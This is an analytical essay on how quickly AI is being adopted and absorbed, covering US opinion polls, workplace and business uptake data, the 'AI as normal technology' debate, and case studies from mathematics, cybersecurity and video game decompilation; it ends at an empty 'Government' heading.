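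Finally, 51% of respondents to a Quinnipiac survey said AI was developing faster than they had expected, while 8% said it was developing more slowly. More women than men were surprised by its speed (56% against 45%). Even Cotra at METR has underestimated AI, so this surprise is not a sign of ignorance. But it affects how well society absorbs AI, because schools and firms that expected slower progress will have planned for that slower pace.

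### Why young adults use AI most and remain sceptical

*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two thirds of Americans under 30 use chatbots, nearly three times the share among those aged 65 and over. The under-30s were also the most pessimistic age group, with 48% expecting AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. Part of the difference is that more of the oldest group were unsure (one in five, compared with 8% of the under-30s).

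It would be easy to conclude that using AI puts people off it. The evidence on individuals points the other way. YouGov (2026) found in March that 47% of all Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative. Among those who had seen others use it but had never used it themselves, 62% did. So within the population non-users are the gloomier ones, and yet the age group with the most users is gloomy as well. Something about being young must outweigh whatever reassurance comes from use. (People who dislike AI also avoid it, so use may not reassure anybody.)

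The job market is probably the main reason young adults worry about AI, since they have to choose careers without knowing how AI will affect them, while people close to retirement have less at stake. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of Generation Z adults (those born from 1997 on) expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. In a YouGov poll, 60% of adults under 30 were very or somewhat worried about AI replacing jobs that they or their families rely on.

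Young people also report both more benefit and more harm from AI in their own lives. In the Fox News poll, 45% of voters under 30 thought AI had helped them personally and 28% thought it had harmed them, compared with 26% and 20% of all voters. Pew found that 20% of adults under 30 thought chatbots hurt their creativity. Only 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, so that is about three in ten young users, compared with about one in ten users aged 65 and over.

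The evidence that young people are disillusioned with AI is weaker than headlines suggest. In YouGov's late May poll, adults under 45 were more likely to expect a positive effect on their own lives than a negative one (45% against 32%), while Pew found the reverse among under-30s (20% positive, 37% negative). The polls used different age bands, and only Pew let people answer "equally positive and negative". Young people who volunteer for online panels may also be keener on technology than most. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) found that 41% of voters under 35 were concerned about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over, which is hard to reconcile with either poll.

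Polls disagree on how views of AI's pace vary by age. Pew found that between 61% and 65% of every age group thought AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC found more concern about the pace among people under 30 than among those 60 or older. In YouGov's early May poll, 64% of under-30s and 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was advancing too fast, and Fox News also found the oldest voters more likely to think so than the youngest.

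Yet six weeks before that January poll, Fox News found that younger voters favored a slow and careful approach more than older voters did, as Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Fox's December question was about developing AI and mentioned China, and the January question was about using AI. Older people may object more to AI in their daily lives, while younger people may worry more about where it is heading. Alternatively, older voters may care more about beating China.

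These surveys give little support to the theory of future shock, which predicts the most distress among people whose lives AI has changed most. Non-users are more negative than users, and 53% of voters in the Fox News poll thought AI hadn't made much difference to their lives. Much of the worry is about what people expect to happen to the country or their children, which can be explained without any present overload. Young people are a partial exception, since they report both more use and more harm.

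### What people know about AI

In June 2026, Gallup (2026) found that 68% of Americans described themselves as very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier. In a Quinnipiac poll that used a stricter threshold, 45% said they knew a great deal or a good amount about it.

These are people's opinions of their own knowledge, which the surveys didn't test, and there are reasons to doubt them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 56% were confident that they could tell a real video from an AI-generated one, but 28% remembered sharing a video that they later found out was AI-generated. The share who have done so must be higher, since some people never find out. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June which country was more advanced in developing AI, 36% chose China, 12% chose the United States and 33% weren't sure, although the companies with the most capable public models, Anthropic,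 OpenAI and Google, are all American.

People also rate AI's abilities fairly low. In YouGov's late May poll, 43% thought AI was currently worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, 21% thought it was about the same and 17% thought it was better. Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and again in 2026 to compare AI with people at particular tasks, including driving a car and giving medical or financial advice. Respondents rated AI worse on every task in both years. The share who rated it worse fell by seven points for driving and five for medical advice, mostly because more people rated AI as about equal.

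These ratings therefore changed by only a few points during three years of rapid progress. The public could still be right, because AI's abilities are uneven, and someone who has watched a chatbot invent a reference has some grounds for calling it worse than a person. But most people have never seen a chatbot complete a task as long as those in METR's tests.

In the late May poll, 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly, but only 38% rated its reasoning as equal to a human's or better. At least 27% of respondents therefore thought AI was moving too fast without believing that its reasoning had caught up with people's. Some may expect it to do so later, but their worry fits better with fears about jobs, fakes and personal data, which don't depend on AI matching human reasoning. Pew found that 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

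Quinnipiac's breakdown by self-rated knowledge suggests that understanding AI better would not make people worry less. Half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The least informed group stood out for its lack of enthusiasm, with 54% not excited at all. Lack of understanding may still add to the unease of people who feel left behind.

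All of these respondents live in the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies and few national rules for them. Their answers are a poor guide to opinion in countries with fewer of these companies or more national rules.

### What people would give up for a slower pace

People can say AI is moving too fast without considering what would be lost by slowing it, so several pollsters have added a trade-off, usually competition with a rival country or the loss of some progress. Balara reported that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In a 2025 Gallup survey, which Vigers and Lall describe in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed. Swartz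 (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found that a majority of 2,702 registered voters favoured stricter regulation even if it risked America's lead.

Support for slowing down therefore holds up against the argument about China, at least in a survey, but it has limits. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, but they also preferred standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The exact margins are somewhat suspect, because the institute campaigns on AI policy and "safety standards" is an attractive phrase. The order of preference is believable, because it matches what other pollsters have found with different wording.

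Falling behind China is still a remote consequence, and a respondent can accept it without being able to say what would change at home. Draeger cites a Politico poll on data centres that shows how a more personal cost can reduce support. In that poll, 37% of people favoured a new data centre in their area. Support dropped to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50.

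A similar question about slower AI could mention medicine. Anthropic found that 48% of Americans ranked curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI. Many of them presumably share the majority view that AI is moving too fast, but the questions above didn't cover whether they would wait another five years for a cure. Some might accept the delay because they think careful development will still produce one. Others might want AI in hospitals to advance quickly and decide that their complaint was about chatbots in schools.

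It is also hard to tell how much the issue matters to people, because both those who worry about AI often and those who rarely think about it can answer "too fast". Questions that ask how concerned people are help a little. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned about AI and another 42% were somewhat concerned. In the same late May survey in which 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly, YouGov asked people to name their most important issue. Inflation came first with 32%, followed by jobs and the economy with 15%, and AI was not on the list.

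## How quickly people and firms are taking up AI

Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, and that 24% used one every day in 2026. In 2024, Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which includes anyone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up, but in 2026 it asked about current use. If the change in wording affected the results, it probably made the rise look smaller than it was.

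Surveys of working-age people find more users. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming put the share of adults aged 18 to 64 using generative AI at 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024. Their quarterly online survey leaves out older people, who use chatbots least, and counts every kind of generative AI, including image generators. The share has risen every quarter, by between 1.4 and 3.9 points, with no sign of levelling off.

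From spring 2025 to spring 2026, that share grew by about a fifth. At the four-month doubling time that METR found, the length of task AI can complete grows eightfold in a year. A share that starts at 52% can't grow eightfold, so the comparison makes uptake look slow. Still, using either growth rate to estimate the other would give a badly wrong answer.

### Use at work

In August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily, according to Gallup's workplace tracker, *Artificial Intelligence*. Gallup gets these figures from web surveys of a randomly recruited panel.

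Daily use is a better sign than occasional use that AI has become part of a job, and it is growing faster. According to Gallup figures in Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, 45% of employees were using AI at work at least a few times a year in August 2025, 23% at least a few times a week and 10% daily. Daily use is most common in technology (44% of employees), finance (29%) and professional services (24%), and ranges from 8% to 17% in the other seven industries that Gallup tracks.

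Bick, Blandin and Deming also ask about use at work, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows that the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* compares three sources on use at work, and one of them, a recent survey by Hartley and co-authors, shows a decrease.

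### Why the figures for businesses are so much lower

The U.S. Census Bureau surveys businesses rather than individuals. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of US businesses using AI at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in early December that the bureau's latest figure was 25.0%.

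Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, explains how the Bureau collects these figures. It surveys a sample of 1.2 million businesses in groups of 200,000, and around 20,000 answered each round in late 2025. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed the question to cover use in any business function. A bakery whose owner writes advertisements with a chatbot could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. On Allen's figures, the share of businesses using AI rose from just under 10% in September 2025 to about 18% in December, but most of that apparent rise came from the change in wording.

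Allen also cites an Atlanta Fed survey of executives, which found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. That is 60 percentage points above the Bureau's figure for about the same time. Allen thinks firm size is the main reason for the gap. The Bureau counts every firm once, and 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees provide 56% of the jobs.

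Firm size can't explain most of the gap, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's own survey answers by employment and gets 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from how the questions are worded and who answers them. Allen notes that senior leaders may feel pressure to say they use AI.

| What the survey counts | Who answers | Earlier | Latest |
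|---|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots (Gottfried and colleagues) | All adults | 33% (summer 2024) | 49% (February 2026) |
| Uses generative AI for any purpose (Bick and colleagues) | Adults aged 18–64 | 44.6% (Q3 2024) | 61.8% (Q2 2026) |
| Uses generative AI for their job (Bick and colleagues) | Workers aged 18–64 | 33.3% (Q3 2024) | 45.2% (Q2 2026) |
| Uses AI at work at least a few times a year (Kemp; Gallup) | Employees | 45% (August 2025) | 53% (August 2026) |
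| Uses AI at work daily (Kemp; Gallup) | Employees | 10% (August 2025) | 16% (August 2026) |
| Business uses AI in any function (Allen; Lichtenberg) | Businesses | 18% (December 2025) | 25.0% (reported December 2026) |

Businesses have underestimated their own uptake of AI. The latest share using it is 2.3 percentage points higher than they expected six months earlier. This is a reason for caution about another forecast on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page, in which executives in most of the seven countries covered expected their firms' use of generative AI to fall over the next three years.

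### Comparison with personal computers and the internet

The claim that AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet rests largely on *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). The three economists reused questions about computers that the US government began asking in 1984, changing "Do you use a computer for your job?" to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They counted the years from the first mass-market version of each technology: the IBM PC in August 1981, the internet's opening to commercial traffic in April 1995, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

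Two years after ChatGPT's release, 39% of working-age adults used generative AI. Computer use was at 20% after three years, and internet use was at 20% after two. AI was ahead of computers because more people used it outside work, 34% against 5%. At work the two were almost level, with 27% of workers using AI in 2024 and 25% using computers in 1984. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raises the overall figure for late 2024 to 45% and concludes that AI has spread faster than the PC at work too.

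These comparisons depend on the start dates. If the count for computers starts in 1977, when the Apple II and two other popular models went on sale, they took seven years to reach a quarter of workers, more than three times as long as AI's two years. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* considers starting the count for AI in 2020, when OpenAI released its earlier model GPT-3. By that count, AI took about four years to reach a quarter of workers, slightly longer than computers took from 1981.

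The first mass-market product is still the most sensible place to start, because a technology can't spread through the population before ordinary people can get hold of it. It does flatter a technology that did its early growing up out of public view, as language models did. (Bick and colleagues chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT.)

Epoch AI found that electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households and telephones about six. Later technologies spread faster, and on that trend ChatGPT should have taken about eight years to reach 10% adoption. Epoch AI estimates that 10% of the US population was using it weekly in less than two years. ChatGPT ran on phones and computers that people already owned, and its basic version was free. Opening a website also takes less commitment than wiring a house, so AI's fast start is weaker evidence of how much people have changed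 their lives for it.

### How much of the working week involves AI

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* uses the same quarterly survey to measure how heavily workers use AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for work in the past week, but only 6.3% of all working hours involved AI. It saved workers 2.2% of all working hours, up from 1.6% in late 2024. If all the savings went to people who had used AI that week, each of them saved a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. These savings are rough estimates because workers had to guess how much longer the same work would have taken without AI.

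Workers often find AI useful but don't think it has changed their workplace much. In a May 2026 Gallup survey of employees whose organisations had introduced AI, 65% reported a positive effect on their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that AI had transformed how their organisation gets work done. Some of the others presumably agreed less strongly. Still, Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* also reports that the benefits are mostly in individual tasks rather than wider systems of work.

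Company accounts show even less. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, looked at the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, without its seven technology giants. He concluded that revenue growth and profit margins have not improved outside the technology sector, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). The Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker is rising fast in a few industries that use AI heavily, while their payrolls shrink. Gains that narrow could easily go unnoticed in an average over hundreds of companies.

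Profit is also a poor test of whether AI saves work. If every firm in an industry saves the same two hours, competition may force them to pass the saving on to customers through lower prices, so profits can stay flat even when the technology is useful. Flat profits are harder to reconcile with the idea that AI is already transforming most firms, since some of those firms should have pulled ahead of their rivals.

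### What happens to the extra code

Software development is a good place to look for the missing gains, because programmers' tools record each step between writing code and releasing a product. But a count of code alone can mislead. If a firm orders its developers to propose twice as many changes to its code, they can comply by splitting each change in two, without improving the product.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked software from the writing of code to its release and use. They combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on which AI tools each developer used. They then compared developers who took up a tool with similar ones who hadn't. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with agents that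 work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work alone.

Much of that gain never reached users. Developers with AI started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total app use.

They explain the loss by a weak link, the work that people still have to do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. It is zero if people and AI must work in fixed proportions and infinite if they are interchangeable. To see how low 0.25 is, suppose AI and people start out contributing equally in the production formula that economists usually use for such problems. If AI then does 180% more work and people do no more than before,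 output rises by only about 24%. Even unlimited AI work would not raise it by more than 26%.

### The argument that people set the pace

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI's effects on society would come slowly even when AI improves fast. The essay divides the path from invention to widespread use into stages. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies turn them into products. People and organisations then decide whether to use the products, and the technology gradually spreads through the economy. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. The effects on society come mostly from the later stages, so Narayanan and Kapoor expected those effects to take decades.

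Narayanan and Kapoor called AI a normal technology, but they said the same of electricity and the internet, so they did not mean that AI was unimportant. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, predict that capability will continue to improve quickly, but still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than capability does. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but each drug must still go through years of clinical trials. They criticise people who treat such limits as fixed, arguing that society can reform its trials and so has some choice over the pace.

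Bick and colleagues found that what AI can do for an occupation predicts fairly well how many people in it use AI, but in 2024 managers used it more than their tasks suggested and office staff used it less. In September 2026 the same economists concluded that understanding why some workers adopt AI may be as important as understanding what work it can do, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* Gallup found that, in organisations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported its use were 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week and 8.7 times as likely to strongly agree that it had transformed how work gets done. Managers may be most supportive of AI where it already works well, so their support may not explain all of the difference.

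Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale of "decades" is harder to support. Four years of data can't confirm it, and the share of people who use AI has grown faster than the spread of earlier technologies would suggest. The data fit their argument better on how deeply people use AI than on how many use it.

### AI that people don't have to adopt

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that their speed limits apply to tools that people must choose, learn and fit into their work, and some AI requires none of that. A company can put AI inside a product people already use, as search companies did when they added AI summaries above their results, so users don't have to decide to adopt it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read these summaries, which is more than use chatbots, and another 10% weren't sure whether they ever had.

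A firm may spend a year connecting its systems to an AI model and then upgrade to a much more capable one with hardly any further effort. Epoch AI found that customers who paid for Anthropic's models through a programming interface moved almost entirely to each new model within two months, because they could plug it into software that already worked.

AI might also do a whole job. An employer who hands customer service over to AI doesn't have to train the existing staff to use it. A new company can start without a customer service department and take business from rivals that are slow to adapt. In software, the estimate of 0.25 describes AI whose work has to wait for a person. If AI also reviewed the code, tested it and decided what to release, that wait would be gone and the estimate would no longer apply.

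There is little sign so far of large-scale job losses from AI. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reached a record of 38,579 in May 2026 and fell to 1,265 in October. Neither count includes jobs that companies quietly stop filling. Goldman also used a model to estimate the net effect, which was a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, which covered businesses in one region of the United States, most firms expected AI to cause little or no change in their staffing over the next year.

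The reply is mainly about AI more capable than what firms have today, so none of this refutes it. The critic oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The reply is strongest for work that is done entirely on a computer and needs nobody's permission. It is much weaker for drug trials, because even AI that did every researcher's job would have to wait to see what happened to the patients.

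AI built into existing products spreads easily because it requires little of users, but this is also its limitation. A search engine can start showing summaries to millions of people overnight without changing how any of them work.

### Wide use and shallow change

Daily use of AI at work rose from 10% to 16% in a year. But only about one in seven employees at organisations with AI strongly agree that it has transformed the work there, and that share would be higher if AI were overwhelming society as a whole. In most workplaces, staff seem to use AI for occasional tasks within routines that have stayed much the same.

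National averages of AI use can't show how evenly the strain of adapting to AI is spread. A teacher who never uses a chatbot still has to mark essays that pupils may have written with one, but surveys of AI use don't count that teacher as affected. Adapting may therefore be hardest in places where few people have chosen to use AI.

Shallow use also bears on Collingridge's worry that a technology becomes too entrenched to control. An employer whose staff use AI for 6% of their hours could change the rules, switch supplier or stop without much trouble. Slok thinks large companies outside technology are already starting to treat AI spending as a cost to contain. Stopping would be far harder in the technology industry, where 44% of employees use AI every day. Most other employers still have time to decide how to use it before habits become fixed. But in August 2026, only 26% of employees told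 Gallup that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI.

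## Fields and institutions that have struggled to keep up

In most workplaces AI has changed a few tasks, but in a handful of fields it has changed the main work within months. Reports from those fields can show whether people struggled because AI moved fast or for some other reason, which national averages can't.

### Mathematics

Research mathematics has changed most abruptly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for one year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (single cases that prove a general statement false) made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI's results were not mainly counterexamples.

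The largest batch came from OpenAI, which on 6 October released 722 papers on 372 open problems (Grossman, *Mathslopapocalypse*, 2026). The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

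Mathematicians could not check and understand results at that rate. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Someone still had to confirm that each formal statement matched what mathematicians had meant by the original problem. The other results needed expert readers, who are scarce. A specialist once told Grossman that perhaps 20 or 30 people in the world could understand her work. OpenAI withdrew three papers and revised 14 within a day, though Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics.

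A correct proof can also add little to people's understanding. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes receiving an AI proof of a problem that the researcher had once failed to solve and had since passed on to others. Repeated questioning of the AI and checks on many examples turned up no fault. But the researcher still couldn't see the intuition behind the proof, and decided it would be easiest to prove the result again personally.

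The most extreme case is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed and long the most prominent open question in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and published the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, he also tried to get a readable version from Claude, but the attempts ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he didn't share one. Quanta expected mathematicians to accept the proof after others had checked the code but before anyone fully understood it. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify it massively in the near future.

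The best-known protest, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), came before both of these releases. In it, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, hardly anyone could solve a famous problem without a new idea, so a solution was good evidence that somebody had one. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea until students could learn it from a textbook. An AI company can now announce a solution and move on, leaving that work to people who may have neither the time nor the wish to do it. The medallists also complained that companies rushed to announce results without properly citing the earlier work they used.

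More than 7,000 people signed within a week, but Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he replied that the meaning of "understanding" has changed before. His example was the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb. The comparison has a weak point, because people wrote that proof, so somebody understood each piece of it. When Alpöge published his proof, nobody, including him, had mastered large parts of it.

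András Juhász of Oxford made a better objection in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. He admits he fears for his own job, and thinks many of his colleagues mistake the same fear for concern about mathematics.

#### Who gets the credit?

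By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) describes a dispute over who should be credited as their authors. The Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles on AI in mathematics, reserves credit for humans, but OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

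The dispute matters because universities hire mathematicians largely on their papers. In a comment that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted, Giovanni Mongardi says everyone condemns a mathematician who buys a finished paper, learns its contents and rewrites it. Yet some accept a mathematician who gives a known question to an AI, understands the answer and writes it down. Mongardi argues that nobody else could tell the two apart, so nobody can claim authorship of a result once AI can prove it.

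Disclosure is the mildest remedy. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements of how authors used AI. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, tried persuasion. Over five days in September, he opened every new paper in two branches of mathematics, noted whether it had such a statement, and wrote to authors about their duty to report their methods. Both approaches rely on honesty, which Mongardi thinks others can't verify. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose that departments avoid this problem by judging people less by papers and more by talks, discussion and oral examination. A candidate who doesn't understand a proof will find it hard to answer questions about it at a blackboard.

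Disclosing AI use also doesn't settle what is owed to the people whose ideas the AI used. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports that OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems drew on one of his favourite techniques and two papers built on it. He was stunned rather than aggrieved, and called the solutions deeply creative.

#### Would a slower pace have helped?

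A slower pace would have helped with some of this. Mathematicians could have read 372 results more carefully if the results had arrived over several years, and they would have had more time to agree on a response. Tao regretted that the medallists, who drafted their text within about a week, had no time to consult colleagues as widely as the Leiden group had. By June, the Leiden Declaration had more than 2,100 signatures and the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. By September 25 leading mathematicians thought they needed another statement, and within a month OpenAI's release gave the field hundreds more results to absorb. That looks like the accumulation of lags that Ogburn described.

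But some of the strain has little to do with speed. Etingof and Gerovitch think mathematicians would have to change how they teach, do research and communicate "even if AI progress stopped today". Isabelle Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, traces part of the trouble to older habits. In *Slow Maths* (Gallagher, 2026), she criticises her profession for treating people who published a lot as heroes, giving ever larger prizes to a few of them and joining a "frantic race for publication". If mathematics had rewarded explaining results as much as being first to prove them, it would have had less to lose when AI started proving them first.

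Companies also chose how to publish. OpenAI could have released the same proofs in smaller batches, with fuller explanations, without making its model any less capable. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that produced them.

One direct harm of AI's speed is that mathematicians have a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. Sharing an idea early was much less risky when a rival needed years to catch up. Keeping ideas secret would reverse centuries of open science.

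### Computer security

AI has made it faster and cheaper to break into computers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use programs that security staff built to test their own defences. They connect these programs to a cheap open model, or to a model they reach through illegally resold access, and let them search for a way in. The programs search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and can run without breaks.

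The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also "noisy", so defenders can detect them fairly easily, at least until someone builds a stealthier tool. But attackers can now find mistakes much faster. A forgotten key (a password for software) might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI agent can find it in minutes.

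Many organisations could not fix such mistakes in time. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, nearly eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but victims often can't tell what kind of attacker was responsible, so AI's share of the increase is uncertain.

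Software makers have responded by hurrying to repair flaws that AI helps them find. The developers of Linux, which runs on most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the core of the system in one month, as the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, noted in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026). At that point, in early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a rise, but the attacks were on familiar weaknesses, and finding and patching new flaws does little for organisations that haven't dealt with their old ones.

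#### Did the patching cause November's outages?

Hurried repairs are also risky, because staff have less time to test a change before installing it. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the failures were linked or caused by a cyberattack.

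The US director of national intelligence attributed one of the outages, at the National Security Agency, to the patching of flaws that AI had found. Microsoft denied that AI caused its own outage. Large systems fail for ordinary reasons every month, and several failures in one week can be a coincidence, so the evidence doesn't support blaming AI for all the outages.

#### Old neglect and new speed

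The NCSC itself puts much of the blame on neglect. In *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026), it warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI that uncovers longstanding weaknesses. They had saved money on security for years, and often came to no harm because skilled attackers were few and their time was expensive. AI has removed that protection, and its speed determined when the organisations would face the consequences of their neglect and how little warning they would get.

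A slowdown at the leading AI companies would not do much for these victims, since the attackers already manage with cheap open models, but it could matter more for future attacks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" on 1 December, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The test is a simulated network, and for this exercise nobody had planted a flaw for the models to find. The NCSC now advises organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. If attackers get models that can hack real networks this well, the finding that they use only old weaknesses may no longer hold.

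### Volunteers who rebuild video games

Hobbyists have long taken old video games apart to recover their source code, the human-readable instructions that a company turns into a finished program. With the source code, they can run a game on new machines, modify it, preserve it or look for glitches that help them finish it faster. The hardest form of this work, matching decompilation, requires writing code that produces exactly the original program. A game of moderate size used to take a group of volunteers years.

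Matching decompilation suits AI well because it is a verifiable task. The administrator of decomp.dev, a site that tracked such projects, goes by Encounter and says recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra follow complex directions much better and write more natural code. But Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that Encounter closed the site in October because AI had "broken" the community side of decompilation.

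Encounter could no longer keep track of which projects people led and which AI mostly did. Newcomers copied unfinished projects, had AI complete them and gave little back to the volunteers who had done the earlier work. Encounter called these copies "hostile forks". Others rushed out barely working versions of a game while volunteers were still decompiling it. VGC, in *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), reported the same complaint about "bad actors" who abuse open projects.

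The closure was narrower than some headlines suggested. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* explains that the site closed only its public index, so the projects listed there can continue elsewhere. But McClure (2026) reports in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that some decompilation communities have given up altogether.

Speed caused part of the trouble. A moderator can get to know a dozen new projects a month but not hundreds, and a rule against hostile forks is hard to enforce when anyone with an AI subscription can make one over a weekend. The site's design also contributed. It had displayed progress bars since its start in 2024 to motivate volunteers, which worked while each fraction of a percent took real effort. Once AI could fill a bar easily, people started doing so to "make number go up", and Encounter saw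 decompilation turn into a "hollow numbers game".

The Fields medallists made a very similar complaint. Solved problems and completed percentages were both good signs of something people valued, until AI could produce them without it. Slower AI progress would only have delayed this.

Archivists who want to save a game, and players who want it on a new machine, benefit because they can now get the code sooner. The people who suffered most were those who mainly wanted to work on the code together.

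### Government

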